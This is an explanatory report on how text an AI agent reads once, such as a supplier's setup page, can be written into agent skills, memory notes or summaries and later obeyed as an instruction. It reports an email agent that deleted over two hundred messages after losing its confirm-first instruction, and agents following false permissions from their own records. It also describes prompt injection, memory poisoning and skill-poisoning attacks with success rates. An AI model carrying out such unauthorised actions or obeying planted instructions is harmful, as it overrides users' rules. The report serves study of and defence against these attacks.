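# Whether AI-written instructions for future agents let content read once be obeyed later

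## What are agent skills, and who writes them?

An agent skill is a stored file of instructions that an AI agent loads when a task matches the file's description. One skill might list the steps for filling in a PDF form, and another the commands for setting up a company's software on a new machine. People write skills, and increasingly agents do too. After finishing a job, an agent records what worked in a file that later agents will load. Some of what it records may come from a web page, an email or another user's session. The agent read that text only as material for the job, but the saved file presents it as an instruction. Whether later agents obey it, and what developers could do about it, depends first on how agents read text.

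### What an agent reads

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is anything the model can call through the software around it, such as a web search, a file reader or a command line. The model writes a call, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

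A model's context is everything the model can read at one step. It includes the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, as well as the user's request, the conversation so far, and the results of tool calls, such as web pages and incoming mail. The context has a limited size, and Anthropic reports that models recall its contents less accurately as it grows, so developers try to keep it short.

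All of this reaches the model as a single run of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases. A database engine can keep a query separate from the values a visitor types into a web form, so that no value runs as a command. A language model has no such separation and predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

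Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, placing instructions in untrusted content so that an agent reading it will follow them. Untrusted content is text that an agent reads during a task and that comes from neither its developer nor its user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in their CV meant for the model that the recruiter uses to score CVs. Programmers eventually fixed the equivalent vulnerability in databases, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this one.

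One response is to teach the model to rank instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared models at the time to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, which gives full access to the machine. It proposed that models defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this first scheme had three levels. It found no published training recipe for more than three or four, and set out to train five. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) says that model providers now deliberately train models to trust system and user messages more than tool output. It adds that ordinary training data have a similar effect, because the conversations in them mostly show models doing what the system prompt asks.

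This ranking relies on the label that the surrounding software attaches to each text, so a wrong label misleads even a well-trained model. The 2024 rule also applies only to conflicts, so the model has nothing to rank when a skill's advice contradicts no other instruction.

### The skill file

Anthropic introduced its skill format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December (Anthropic, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, 2025). A skill in this format is a folder containing at least a SKILL.md file. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, the file opens with a short header that must give a name (at most 64 characters) and a description of what the skill does and when to use it (at most 1,024 characters). The body follows the header and contains the instructions, in any form the writer likes. The folder may also hold reference documents, templates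 and scripts.

An agent does not read all of this at once:

- When it starts up, the software puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, at a cost of about 100 tokens each.
- If the model judges that the task at hand fits a description, it loads the whole body, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens.
- It opens or runs the other files only when the task needs them.

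The description therefore works as a trigger. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, stresses that the match is probabilistic, that no compiler confirms the right skill loaded, and that a badly described skill may never load. A user can also call a skill by name, which avoids relying on the match.

Unlike a skill's prose instructions, its scripts can act on a machine without the model ever reading them. Anthropic's own PDF skill, for example, includes a Python script that lists the fields in a form, and Claude can run it without loading the code into its context. A skill's header can also grant permissions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an optional header field lists tools that the model may use without asking the user while the skill is active, according to Anthropic's documentation. Once loaded, the skill's body stays in the conversation for the rest of the session.

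The specification does not require a skill to record its provenance, meaning who or what produced the text and which sources it drew on. A writer could list sources in the free-form metadata field, which the specification's example uses for an author and a version number.

### Other text that agents leave for later

Anthropic's documentation of memory in Claude Code describes two places besides skills where text outlasts the task that produced it. The first is the project guidance file, named either CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, the latter of which other coding agents also read. It holds build commands, conventions and standing rules, and Claude Code normally loads it at the start of every session as a user message after the system prompt. The second is automatic memory, which consists of notes Claude writes for itself about the user's preferences, corrections it has received, project decisions,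 and where to find outside information. This feature is on by default in local sessions. An index of the notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, loads at the start of each conversation, and Claude opens the longer notes as needed.

The documentation describes guidance files as instructions that the user writes, but Claude can draft them too. One built-in command has Claude examine a codebase and draft the guidance file, including relevant parts of rule files written for other coding tools. Claude also labels each memory note with its kind, and the software adds the time of the last change. A feedback label implies that a user said something, but neither the label nor the time identifies a web page or message that the content came from.

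The last kind of carried-over text is the summary. When a long session nears its context limit, the software has the model condense the history and continues from the condensed version, which is called compaction. In Claude Code, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output. Anthropic recommends clearing old tool results as one of the safest ways to save space, since an agent rarely needs to see a raw result again. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the main guidance file from disk and re-attaches recently used skills, keeping the first 5,000 tokens of each up to a combined limit of 25,000. So a web page the agent consulted is among the first things removed, but what the agent wrote based on it can stay.

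*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, defines memory as a record of what happened and a skill as a record of how to act. This distinction is useful for sorting research systems, but it is weak in practice because agents also act on recorded facts. For example, a note that a project's packages come from a certain server has the form of a fact, but an agent that has to install packages will act on it. Grouping by authorship makes more sense here. A machine-written instruction is a skill, memory note or guidance file whose text a model produced, whether or not a person later approved it.

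### People, marketplaces and agents

An agent loads skills from a skill library, the collection available to it. These skills come from three sources. The most familiar is a person who knows the work, who may be the user, a colleague or someone at the company that sells the agent. Anthropic's guidance compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee.

Users also install skills written by strangers from marketplaces. These skills can be malicious, like any other software. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a major marketplace and stole access keys, browser credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from sources they trust and to audit anything else before use. Destefanis similarly advises treating a third-party skill as a software dependency, and adds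 that skills that fetch outside content deserve particular suspicion because that content can change after the user has approved the skill.

Agents also write skills. Anthropic suggests that users ask Claude, while working on a task, to capture its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill, and it hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Researchers have gone further with self-evolving agents, which turn their trajectories into skills or notes for later use without retraining the model. A trajectory is the record of one task: what the agent read, what it did and how the task ended. An early example, Voyager, played Minecraft in 2023 and stored its successful solutions as code, but most of the work is much newer. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time and on neighbouring topics, and 103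 of them date from the first five months of 2026. Li describes such systems as both choosing which skill to read and changing the store that future agents will read from.

Developers want this because agents keep solving the same problems. An agent may need several attempts to find the right format for a command, and that discovery is usually lost when the session ends. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Alibaba to keep and share such discoveries. It collects trajectories from many users' agents, including the results of tool calls, and groups them by the skill each one used. Another agent, the evolver, studies each group and then refines the skill, creates a new one or changes nothing. Overnight, the system runs the old and new versions on tasks from the day's interactions and has a model compare the outcomes. If the new version does better on success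 and stability, every user's agent receives it the next day. Users don't have to do anything and don't see the process. Ma and colleagues tried the system in a simulated deployment with eight users over six days. The overnight test does not check where a skill's contents came from.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trace2Skill* that writing skills by hand does not scale and that skills a model drafts from general knowledge tend to miss practical pitfalls. Their system gives individual trajectories to separate analyst agents, some looking at failures and some at successes, and merges the proposed edits into one skill folder, favoring lessons that recur. The gains can carry over between models, but they are uneven. In the best case, a skill that a smaller Qwen model distilled from its own trajectories raised a larger Qwen model's score on a set of table questions by 57.65 percentage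 points over the initial draft skill. The same skill lowered the larger model's score by 7.7 points on one of three spreadsheet measures. Jiang and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which self-generated skills slightly hurt performance while curated ones helped.

How widely a machine-written instruction spreads depends on where it is saved. Claude Code's automatic memory stays on one machine. A skill saved in a project's folder reaches everyone who works on that project. A library that a developer or project distributes to its users can reach people with no connection to the session that produced the text.

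### A line from a supplier's setup page

Suppose a developer asks an agent to get a project running. The project uses a component from an outside supplier, so the agent opens the supplier's setup page and finds an instruction to use a certain package server, the machine from which a project downloads the ready-made code it depends on. The agent follows the instruction, and the installation works. To save time in future, the agent then writes a skill on project setup and includes the line about the server.

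This can go wrong without an attacker. The supplier's advice to install from its server may be right for its own component, but in the skill it can easily read as the way to install everything. Whoever runs that server can then supply code to every machine whose agent follows the skill. The supplier may also move the server or let its address lapse, and the skill file will still list the old address.

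Claude Code has a similar feature. Anthropic's documentation describes a command that gets a project's application running from a clean environment, captures the install commands, settings and launch script that worked, and commits them to the project as a skill. From then on, any other agent in the project follows these recorded steps instead of working them out again. The documentation does not discuss steps taken from outside pages, but presumably an install command from such a page would be recorded too if it worked.

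David C passes on a proposed rule from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, the first agent would have only the powers one would give the supplier while it reads the supplier's page. But the agent that sets up the project next month may never open that page. It opens a file in the project's own skill folder, written by an agent working for the project's developer.

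That later agent could treat the line as a supplier's claim and check it again before using it. It could treat the line as a test result showing that this server worked once, for one task, a month ago. Or it could treat the line as the project's rule and install from the server without further thought. The words in the file may be identical in all three cases, so they may not settle how much authority the line should have.

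## How does text an agent once read become a rule that a later agent follows?

Suppose the supplier's setup page tells only customers who use version 3 of the supplier's component to install it from the supplier's own package server. A month later, the project's setup skill contains the line "Install packages from the supplier's server", and an agent follows it while setting up something unrelated. The advice went from the page to that action in seven steps. One agent read the page, and its software recorded the session. That agent, or a separate model working through old sessions, then selected what seemed worth keeping, rewrote it as advice and stored it in a skill. Later, another agent loaded the skill and acted on it.

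### From the page to the skill file

The agent loses almost no information when it reads the page. The model's context contains the full wording, including the version number, and the software has labelled it as the result of a web request. The agent can still compare the advice with the project's own settings or ask the user about it. A prompt-injection filter would find nothing, because the supplier wrote honest advice for its customers. The agent uses the server, and the installation succeeds.

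When an agent records a conversation, the record can lose who said what. Before compacting a long session into a summary, some programs turn the whole conversation into one string of text, in which the speakers' names are just more text. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, ran the summarising prompts of nine coding agents on synthetic conversations in which a document imitated a user's approval. Five of the agents flatten the conversation, and their summaries presented the false approval as the user's own in 87–100% of trials. The other four keep each message's speaker in a separate field, and their summaries never made this error. They often kept the text, but attributed it to a document. Dabirsiaghi also tested a later check that compared what the summaries attributed to the user with what the user had typed. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly demoted 2% of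 legitimate content.

Even an accurate summary can be attributed to the wrong speaker. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and each time the software inserted the model's summary as a user message. This happened in Codex even though it is one of the four agents that keep speakers separate in the conversation to be summarized. In the setup example, if the summary mentioned that the project installs from the supplier's server, the model would read this as coming from the user.

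Next, a model selects lessons from the record. A single agent may look back at what worked. Systems that serve many users tend to compare batches of trajectories, since comparison separates reusable patterns from the accidents of one task (*Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution*, a 2026 survey). *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "promotion" for the step at which something in a trajectory becomes an instruction in a skill, and splits it into three conditions: the record must reach the model that writes skills, that model must attribute a success to the behaviour or a failure to its absence, and the behaviour must survive into the finished text. The second condition is the hardest to meet. In the paper's tests, one planted record in a batch of 30 usually failed to get into the skill, while two or three usually succeeded.

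Crediting the supplier's server is reasonable, because the installation worked. But the record includes no comparison with the project's normal server, which might have worked just as well. A reviewer could stop the line here by asking for that comparison. Testing whether the new skill completes its tasks would not stop it, because the skill does complete them.

Rewriting does the most damage in this example. It removes the version number, changes one component to all packages, and leaves out that the supplier was speaking about its own product. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in memory notes, though not in skills. They built 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same claim came from the user in one conversation and from a source with no right to settle the matter, such as a third-party report, in the other. One of their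 seven categories was an outside procedure that turns into a standing rule, as in the setup example. Seven models wrote notes under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory products.

In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes kept a claim but dropped the limits of its source. When the source lacked authority, the notes left the claim out in 74.0% of cases, kept it without its limits in 17.8%, and kept both in 8.2%, so most of the protection came from leaving the claim out. When the researchers marked the claim as something to store, the share with lost limits rose to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, any doubt and any endorsement cut that share to 9.9%, and the models still kept the claim about as often. A model that writes up a lesson it has already selected is probably closer to the marked condition, so 17.8% may understate the risk for skills.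 The models also saw a label for every speaker, which suggests that a well-kept record does not guarantee well-attributed notes.

Errors accumulate when a model repeatedly revises its own notes. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had models maintain structured records of who may do what in simulated companies, and had other models act on those records. The acting models carried out 0.8% of the requests they should have refused when the model writing the records had seen the whole history at once, and 27.7% when it had updated the records piece by piece without seeing the earlier history again.

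Storing puts the line in the project's skill folder, next to instructions the developers wrote. Version control may show which agent or developer saved the file, but Chen and colleagues point out that such a record can be accurate and still mislead. An authorised system did write the skill, even if it worked from untrusted evidence. A person could review the file at this point, or the software could quarantine new skills or give them an expiry date. Keeping the original sessions also helps. When Cerruti and colleagues had the writers rebuild their records from the full history at regular intervals, unauthorised actions fell from 27.7% to 4.3%, although later updates could corrupt the rebuilt records again.

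### From the skill file to the next installation

The later agent loads the skill because its task matches a description such as "project setup". It then reads the line about package servers along with the rest of the skill, though it wasn't looking for that advice and the project may no longer use the supplier's component. The line is now labeled as part of a skill, whereas the original page was labeled as a tool result. Narrowing the description, or tying the skill to the component and version it came from, would keep the line out of some unrelated jobs.

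When the later agent acts, it has little information about whether the user authorised the action. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a note and a task that depended on it. When the note omitted its source, the models took the action in 50.3% of cases where nobody had authorised it and 49.4% of matching cases where the user had, so they hardly distinguished between the two. When the note named the source in its wording, the rate of unauthorised action fell only to 40.5%.

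Cerruti and colleagues found that acting models followed a false permission in 99.0% of trials, and in 1 of 390 after the researchers corrected the record. Their first figure is higher partly because they counted only records that explicitly granted the permission, and chose acting models that had never refused an authorised request when the records were right. The effect of the correction is more informative. Nothing else changed between the two runs, so the result means that a well-behaved agent can break its user's rules just by trusting its own files.

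A control outside the model can still block this last step. If the company allows downloads only from servers on an approved list, the installation fails whatever the skill contains.

### Authority, origin and persistence

Since the first agent read the line, it has gained authority, lost the record of where it came from, and persisted beyond the session. Promoting a line into a skill tends to cause all three changes at once, but each can happen without the others.

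If an agent saves a copy of the supplier's page in a folder of reference documents, the text outlasts the session, but the copy still shows who wrote it and no agent has to obey it. An unsigned entry in a file of unverified tips has lost its origin but gained no authority. If a maintainer checks the server, approves it for all installations and cites the supplier's page, the line gains authority and keeps its origin. This is endorsement, a deliberate decision by an authorised person or process to give a text more authority than its sources had.

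Text can also gain authority and lose its origin within one session. Fei and colleagues tested a banking agent whose user had stated which account should receive the rent. The agent also read a notice that gave a different account as plain data. A separate program, Progent, decided which payments to permit by having a model read the latest user message. Progent never permitted a payment to the notice's account when it worked from the user's own words, but when a summary took the place of that message, it permitted one in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another.

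Promotion becomes laundering when it gives untrusted content the authority of a trusted instruction and drops the record of where that content came from. Zhan and colleagues use "laundering" only for attacks, but Cerruti and colleagues apply it to errors that involve no attacker, and their usage fits the setup page better.

Of the three changes, the lost origin is the hardest to reverse. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any checker that receives only text and not who wrote it. Suppose it accepts a legitimate record with probability *p* and a forged imitation with probability *q*. Then *p* − *q* cannot exceed the total variation distance between what the checker reads in the two cases, which is 0 when nothing distinguishes them and 1 when they never coincide. At a distance of 0, the checker must accept both equally often, whatever prompt or model it uses. The same reasoning applies to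 honest mistakes. The setup skill could contain the same line if the company's own administrator had chosen the server, and an agent that has only the line cannot determine whether that happened. For this reason, *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes that software set a text's origin from the channel it arrived on.

### Old advice and local advice

The histories that Cerruti and colleagues wrote contain no attackers. In one, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 with a vendor on lunches and coffee, and later narrows the permission to lunches. A purchasing record then lists the vendor under lunches and reception refreshments. The record can't authorize spending, but the model adds the record's category to the permission, and an agent later orders $6,000 of refreshments.

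Repetition alone can do similar harm. In purchasing histories that differed only in how often someone restated a superseded permission, the models recorded false permissions for 0.5% of unauthorised requests with no restatements, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four. The models can also fail to save a legitimate change, which leaves the old permission active. This was the main cause of false permissions in the cybersecurity cases. All of these histories are synthetic and concern permissions, so the rates may not carry over to procedures such as installing software.

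Some evidence also comes from real use. Cerruti and colleagues cite a February 2026 news report about an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. When its context was compacted, the agent reportedly lost that instruction, then deleted more than two hundred messages it had only been asked to review. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's report of a summary that presented the assistant's own plan as something the user had authorised.

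Advice can also be right where an agent found it but wrong elsewhere. *OEP* (2026) turns this into an attack by giving self-evolving agents experiences that are correct in their own setting but do not transfer. When the agents reflect on these experiences, they draw misleading lessons. An attacker picks the experiences in that study, but ordinary work presumably produces many like them, such as the supplier's advice about version 3.

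Stale advice is also hard to spot because nothing in a saved rule shows its age. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, warns that companies often assume AI memory is accurate because it is permanent. A supplier that moves its server will probably correct its setup page, but the skill will change only if an agent happens to read the page again and saves the correction.

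### How repeated loading adds up

An invented calculation shows why a stored rule can matter more than a page that an agent reads once. Suppose that a line has a probability of 0.2 of entering a skill, that 50 later sessions load the skill, and that agents obey the line in 30% of the sessions that load it. The expected number of obeyed instances is

0.2 × 50 × 0.3 = 3.

An instruction that an agent reads once and obeys with probability 0.3 is obeyed 0.3 times on average. If agents obey a stored instruction at the same rate each time the skill loads, the ratio of its average to that of the single reading is the chance that it enters the skill times the number of loads, here 0.2 × 50 = 10. At that chance of entry, the stored instruction has the higher average once the skill has loaded more than five times.

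The average of 3 comes from very uneven outcomes. Four times out of five, the line never enters the skill and no later agent obeys it. The fifth time, agents obey it about 15 times. If the sessions are independent, the chance that any agent obeys the line is therefore about 0.2, lower than the 0.3 for the one-time instruction. Promotion can thus reduce the chance that the line is ever obeyed while increasing the average number of times agents obey it tenfold.

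The calculation assumes that the obedience rate stays at 30%, that the skill loads equally often with or without the line, and that nobody edits or removes the line. It leaves out the chance that the first agent obeys the page when reading it. It also counts every instance of obedience equally, although a tenth installation from a bad server may add little harm on a machine the first already compromised. Finally, it treats the chance of entry as fixed, although agents' obedience now might affect what enters the skill later.

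### When a rule produces its own evidence

Suppose 20 agents, working for different users, load the setup skill, install from the supplier's server and succeed. All 20 used that server because they had read the same line in the skill. The next time a model reviews the trajectories, their success can look like independent confirmation, especially since these systems search for recurring success. The sessions show that the server still works, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it was the right choice. Requiring several users to support a lesson would not catch the error, because the sessions do come from different users.

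Chen and colleagues say this feedback loop is possible, but they did not measure it, and their experiments stop after one round of skill writing. They suggest keeping a history of skill versions so that a reviewer can separate new evidence from behaviour that an earlier version caused. They also suggest running tasks without the skill to see whether agents still behave the same way.

The nearest measurement comes from Cerruti and colleagues, who fed an agent's log of its own decisions back into its history for three rounds. A comparison group received the same number of updates with neutral content. The models created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, against 4 in the comparison group. Yet the rate of unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points. The larger effect was that agents carried out a smaller share of authorised requests, ending 14.3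 percentage points below the comparison group. So models do wrongly treat a record of an agent's past actions as evidence of permission, but over three rounds this mostly made the agents less useful. A skill library that rewards recurring success might behave differently over months of use.

Rules can also spread by imitation. *EVOMAL* (2026) reports that when coding agents write new skills, they copy patterns from skills they have read. In tests on six models, malicious behaviour spread this way and persisted after the researchers removed the skills they had planted. Agents can copy a pattern without counting how often it has worked, so requiring stronger evidence would not necessarily stop the spread.

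### Is this only prompt injection under a new name?

Security researchers already have names for much of this. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) treats it as prompt injection that has spread from single interactions to stored state, and calls it cross-session stored prompt injection. Another known attack is memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets harmful records into an agent's long-term memory. In MINJA, a memory poisoning attack from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), an ordinary user uses only queries to plant records that mislead the agent when it later serves other users.

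The objection is mostly right when there is an attacker. The text gets in by a known route and persists in a known way. The remaining question is whether it matters that an agent rewrites the text, rather than the software storing and retrieving a poisoned record unchanged.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, compared agents that retrieved a raw record with agents that retrieved a note a small Qwen model had written from it. In the researchers' own scenarios, agents carried out the attacker's action 100% of the time with the raw record and 93.3% of the time with the note. In scenarios derived from AgentDojo, a set of security tests for agents, the figures were 100% and 49.0%. Rewriting the record did not make the attack more likely to succeed, and in the AgentDojo scenarios it roughly halved the success rate.

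The rewriting removed the evidence that a defender would use. Across the models tested on the AgentDojo scenarios, at least 95.8% of the notes presented outside content as the user's history or something similar. A prompt-injection filter applied to the notes changed none of these results. A filter for unsafe content cut attacks from 93.3% to 20.0% on one set of scenarios but had no effect on another. Both filters ran on the rewritten notes, so these results do not show how much of the failure was due to rewriting and how much to weak filters.

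Rewriting also makes a text apply more widely. An agent that retrieves the setup page can see that it concerns version 3 of one component, but the line in the skill applies to every package. A skill may also combine lessons from many sessions, in which case deleting the original page or session does not delete the rule. However, an attacker faces more obstacles. Chen and colleagues note that software puts a poisoned document straight into the model's context when it retrieves it, whereas promotion also requires a model to credit the behaviour and write it down.

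The older terms "injection" and "poisoning" fit poorly when the supplier of the text is honest, because both imply that someone planted it. Defences designed around those terms look for signs of planting, and the setup line has none. A check can catch the resulting rule only by comparing it with the page it came from, so the software must have kept a link between the two.

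## How often does planted material end up in the skills an agent writes?

The simplest way to count how often outside text turns into an instruction is to plant something recognisable among the records and then search the new skill for it. This measures an attack, whereas the supplier in the setup example meant no harm. The results are still relevant to the supplier's case, because a system that writes skills puts honest and planted records through the same steps.

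The most detailed measurement comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested an attack they call PoisonedEvolution in August 2026. The attacker is an ordinary user of a system that learns from many users' sessions. They can read the skill they want to corrupt and contribute a few records of their own tasks, but they can't see other users' records or the system's prompts and filters. They also can't edit the skill library, so planted behaviour gets into a skill only if the system's own model writes it there.

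### Three planted records in thirty

The attack has to meet all three conditions for promotion, which Chen and colleagues call *inclusion* (the records reach the model that writes skills), *attribution* (the model credits the behaviour) and *realization* (the behaviour survives into the finished skill). The chance of success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(inclusion) × P(attribution, given inclusion) × P(realization, given both).

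Chen and colleagues held inclusion fixed by submitting their records through each system's normal route, so their experiments mainly measure attribution and realization. A stricter filter on incoming records would lower all the rates they report.

The main experiment used SkillClaw, the Alibaba system that updates shared skills overnight. The researchers took 300 logs of an agent working on 100 spreadsheet tasks and converted them into user sessions. In each trial, SkillClaw received 30 records, 3 of them planted, and ran one cycle of updates to an existing spreadsheet skill. A program then compared the new skill with the old one, using rules the researchers had fixed in advance. A trial counted as a success if the text added to the skill contained both the planted action and the object or setting it applied to. The skill embedding rate is the number of successful trials divided by the number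 of completed trials.

The planted behaviours came from four families: sending data to an outside address, deleting files, changing the server that software packages come from, and switching off safety checks. Six models each wrote skills in 25 trials per family, and the behaviour got into the skill this often:

| Model writing the skill | Sending data out | Deleting files | Changing the package server | Switching off checks | Total |
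|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 22 | 7 | 24 | 70 of 100 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21 | 23 | 18 | 25 | 87 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 23 | 24 | 23 | 94 of 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 21 | 25 | 24 | 95 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 of 100 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 of 100 |
| All six | 137 of 150 | 139 of 150 | 124 of 150 | 146 of 150 | 546 of 600 |

Across six models, the planted behaviour was written into the skill in 91.0% of trials. Each model ran the same number of trials, so this is a plain average, and a different set of models would have given a different figure. GPT-5.4 wrote the behaviour into the skill in 70 of 100 trials, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and the larger Qwen model did so every time. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the order of the models' rates as a ranking of model quality or size.

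The package-server column is closest to the setup example and has the lowest total. All but one of its 26 failures came from GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can easily dismiss advice about package servers as unrelated to spreadsheets, or drop it because of the model's safety training. The same advice would be on topic in a skill about setting up a project, so the spreadsheet result may understate how easily a line like the supplier's gets into one, although nobody has tested that.

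SkillClaw can also write a skill where none existed. Four models doing this included the planted behaviour in 490 of 600 trials, or 81.7%. This rate is lower than the one for revised skills, but the set of models differs, so it doesn't show that new skills are safer.

### Why repetition works so well

The rate depends heavily on how many records contain the same planted behaviour. With one planted record in 30, the behaviour reached the skill in 5 of 25 trials. With two it did so in 21, and with three in all 25. If each record had an independent 20% chance of getting the behaviour into the skill, two records would have succeeded in about 9 trials and three in about 12. The observed numbers are far higher, so the records must reinforce each other.

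Chen and colleagues also kept the number of planted records at three and changed the size of the pool. The planted behaviour ended up in the skill in 25 of 25 trials with a pool of 10 or 30, and in 22 of 25 with a pool of 100. Three records in 100 and a single record in 30 are both about 3% of the pool, but the three records succeeded in 88% of trials and the single record in 20%. The number of matching records mattered much more than their share. A cap on the share that any one user may contribute would therefore do little in a large system, where three records are a tiny fraction of the total.

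An attack using one record in 100 failed in all 5 trials. This is weak evidence, because an attack that works 20% of the time would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. These tests also used a model on which three records in 30 always worked. The behaviour got through less often on GPT-5.4, so the success rate presumably rises more slowly there.

SkillClaw looks for repetition because, Ma and colleagues argue, one user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a fix that suits only that user. Ni and colleagues made Trace2Skill favour recurring lessons because an edit that recurs across independent records probably reflects the task itself.

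Waiting for a pattern to recur before learning it normally filters out accidents. Suppose an accident, such as a pointless extra step, turns up in 1% of sessions. In a batch of 30 sessions, it will appear at least once about 26% of the time, but three or more times only about 0.3% of the time. A system that waits for three sightings will therefore learn almost nothing from such accidents.

But the calculation assumes that the sessions are independent. If an attacker sends three matching records, the second and third look like confirmation but add no evidence. Developers can't fix this by having the system ignore repetition, because then it would start learning from accidents again. Chen and colleagues tried counting independent users instead of records, which helps against a lone attacker but not when separate users have all read the same setup page.

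Repetition alone isn't enough, since the model also has to connect the behaviour with the outcome. When the planted records gave little sign of that connection, the behaviour reached the skill in 8 of 25 trials in one version of the test and 11 of 25 in another. When the connection was clear, it reached the skill in every trial. The form of the behaviour also mattered. Three versions of the same data-leaking behaviour succeeded in 0, 18 and 25 of 25 trials, though they differed in more than one way.

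### A second system lets different things through

Chen and colleagues repeated the attack on Trace2Skill, again with 3 of the 30 records planted. Trace2Skill uses separate analysts and merges in stages, which gives a behaviour more chances to drop out. The planted behaviour got into the skill in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%).

The four families of behaviour ranked differently in Trace2Skill than in SkillClaw. Switching off safety checks was the easiest behaviour to plant in SkillClaw, where it succeeded in 146 of 150 trials, but the hardest in Trace2Skill, where it succeeded in 28 of 150. In Trace2Skill, deleting files succeeded in 124 trials, changing the package server in 116, and sending data out in 101.

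Chen and colleagues attribute this to what each system asks its model to do. All the records here showed failed tasks, and Trace2Skill's analysts had to find out what was missing. A different package server can look like the missing piece, but switching off a safety check rarely looks like a fix for a broken spreadsheet. SkillClaw summarises whole sessions, so a change to the checks can pass as ordinary workflow advice. If they are right, how easily each of the four behaviours can be planted depends on the system, and a detector tuned on one system may miss what gets through in another.

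Although Trace2Skill has a lower average than SkillClaw, the planted advice about a package server in the setup example ended up in its skills only slightly less often, in 77.3% of trials compared with 82.7% for SkillClaw.

### What the 91% leaves out

The planted text referred only to harmless test addresses, a temporary folder and toy settings, and nobody ran any of it. This was responsible, but it means the reported rates may be too high for openly harmful instructions. A model might write an instruction to clear a temporary folder into a skill but refuse a more alarming one to delete a user's source files. The rates are probably a better guide to advice that looks harmless, like the advice on the supplier's page.

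A trial also counts as a success whenever the behaviour is written into the skill, whether or not a later agent would load the skill, follow that line, or have the permissions to carry it out. Every trial involved spreadsheets, and rates might be higher or lower for work in which agents constantly read outside pages, such as installing software.

The most important limit for SkillClaw itself is that Chen and colleagues switched off two optional checks, one on the quality of incoming sessions and the other an overnight test that a new version must pass before publication. The overnight test rejects many updates for ordinary reasons. Ma and colleagues list its results over six nights for four categories of task, which makes 24 occasions. The evolver proposed new text on 19 of them, and 6 of those 19 proposals passed. All four proposals from the first night passed, but only 2 of the 15 later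 ones did.

So a planted behaviour would often fail to reach SkillClaw's users because the update carrying it failed, and the 91% is not the rate at which poisoned skills would reach them. If poisoned updates passed as often as ordinary ones, the 91% would fall to about 29% per update (0.91 × 6/19), or about 12% at the later nights' pass rate. These estimates are rough because they rely on a handful of decisions on other tasks, and an attacker could try again the next night.

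Whether a poisoned update would pass as often as a clean one depends on how well the skill still does its job. Chen and colleagues tested one poisoned spreadsheet skill on 100 ordinary tasks. The agent fully solved 20.0% of them with the skill and 18.0% with no skill at all, so the planted text evidently didn't ruin the skill. But SkillClaw's publishing check compares a new skill with the version it would replace, and this test didn't. The original logs also came from these same tasks, which may inflate the skill's result a little.

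### Two other attacks

In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used only records of tasks that an agent had actually solved. Their attacker picks 15 records that share a habit that was right for those tasks, and may attach notes to them. The aim is to produce a skill that recommends the habit where it is wrong. Among test questions that an agent had answered correctly with an ordinary skill, the researchers counted how many it got wrong with the poisoned skill in a way that showed it was following the habit. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share ranged from 17.86% to 95.71%, the paper's headline figure, across three kinds of task and two skill-writing systems. With GPT-5.5, it ranged from 17.24% to 52.30%.

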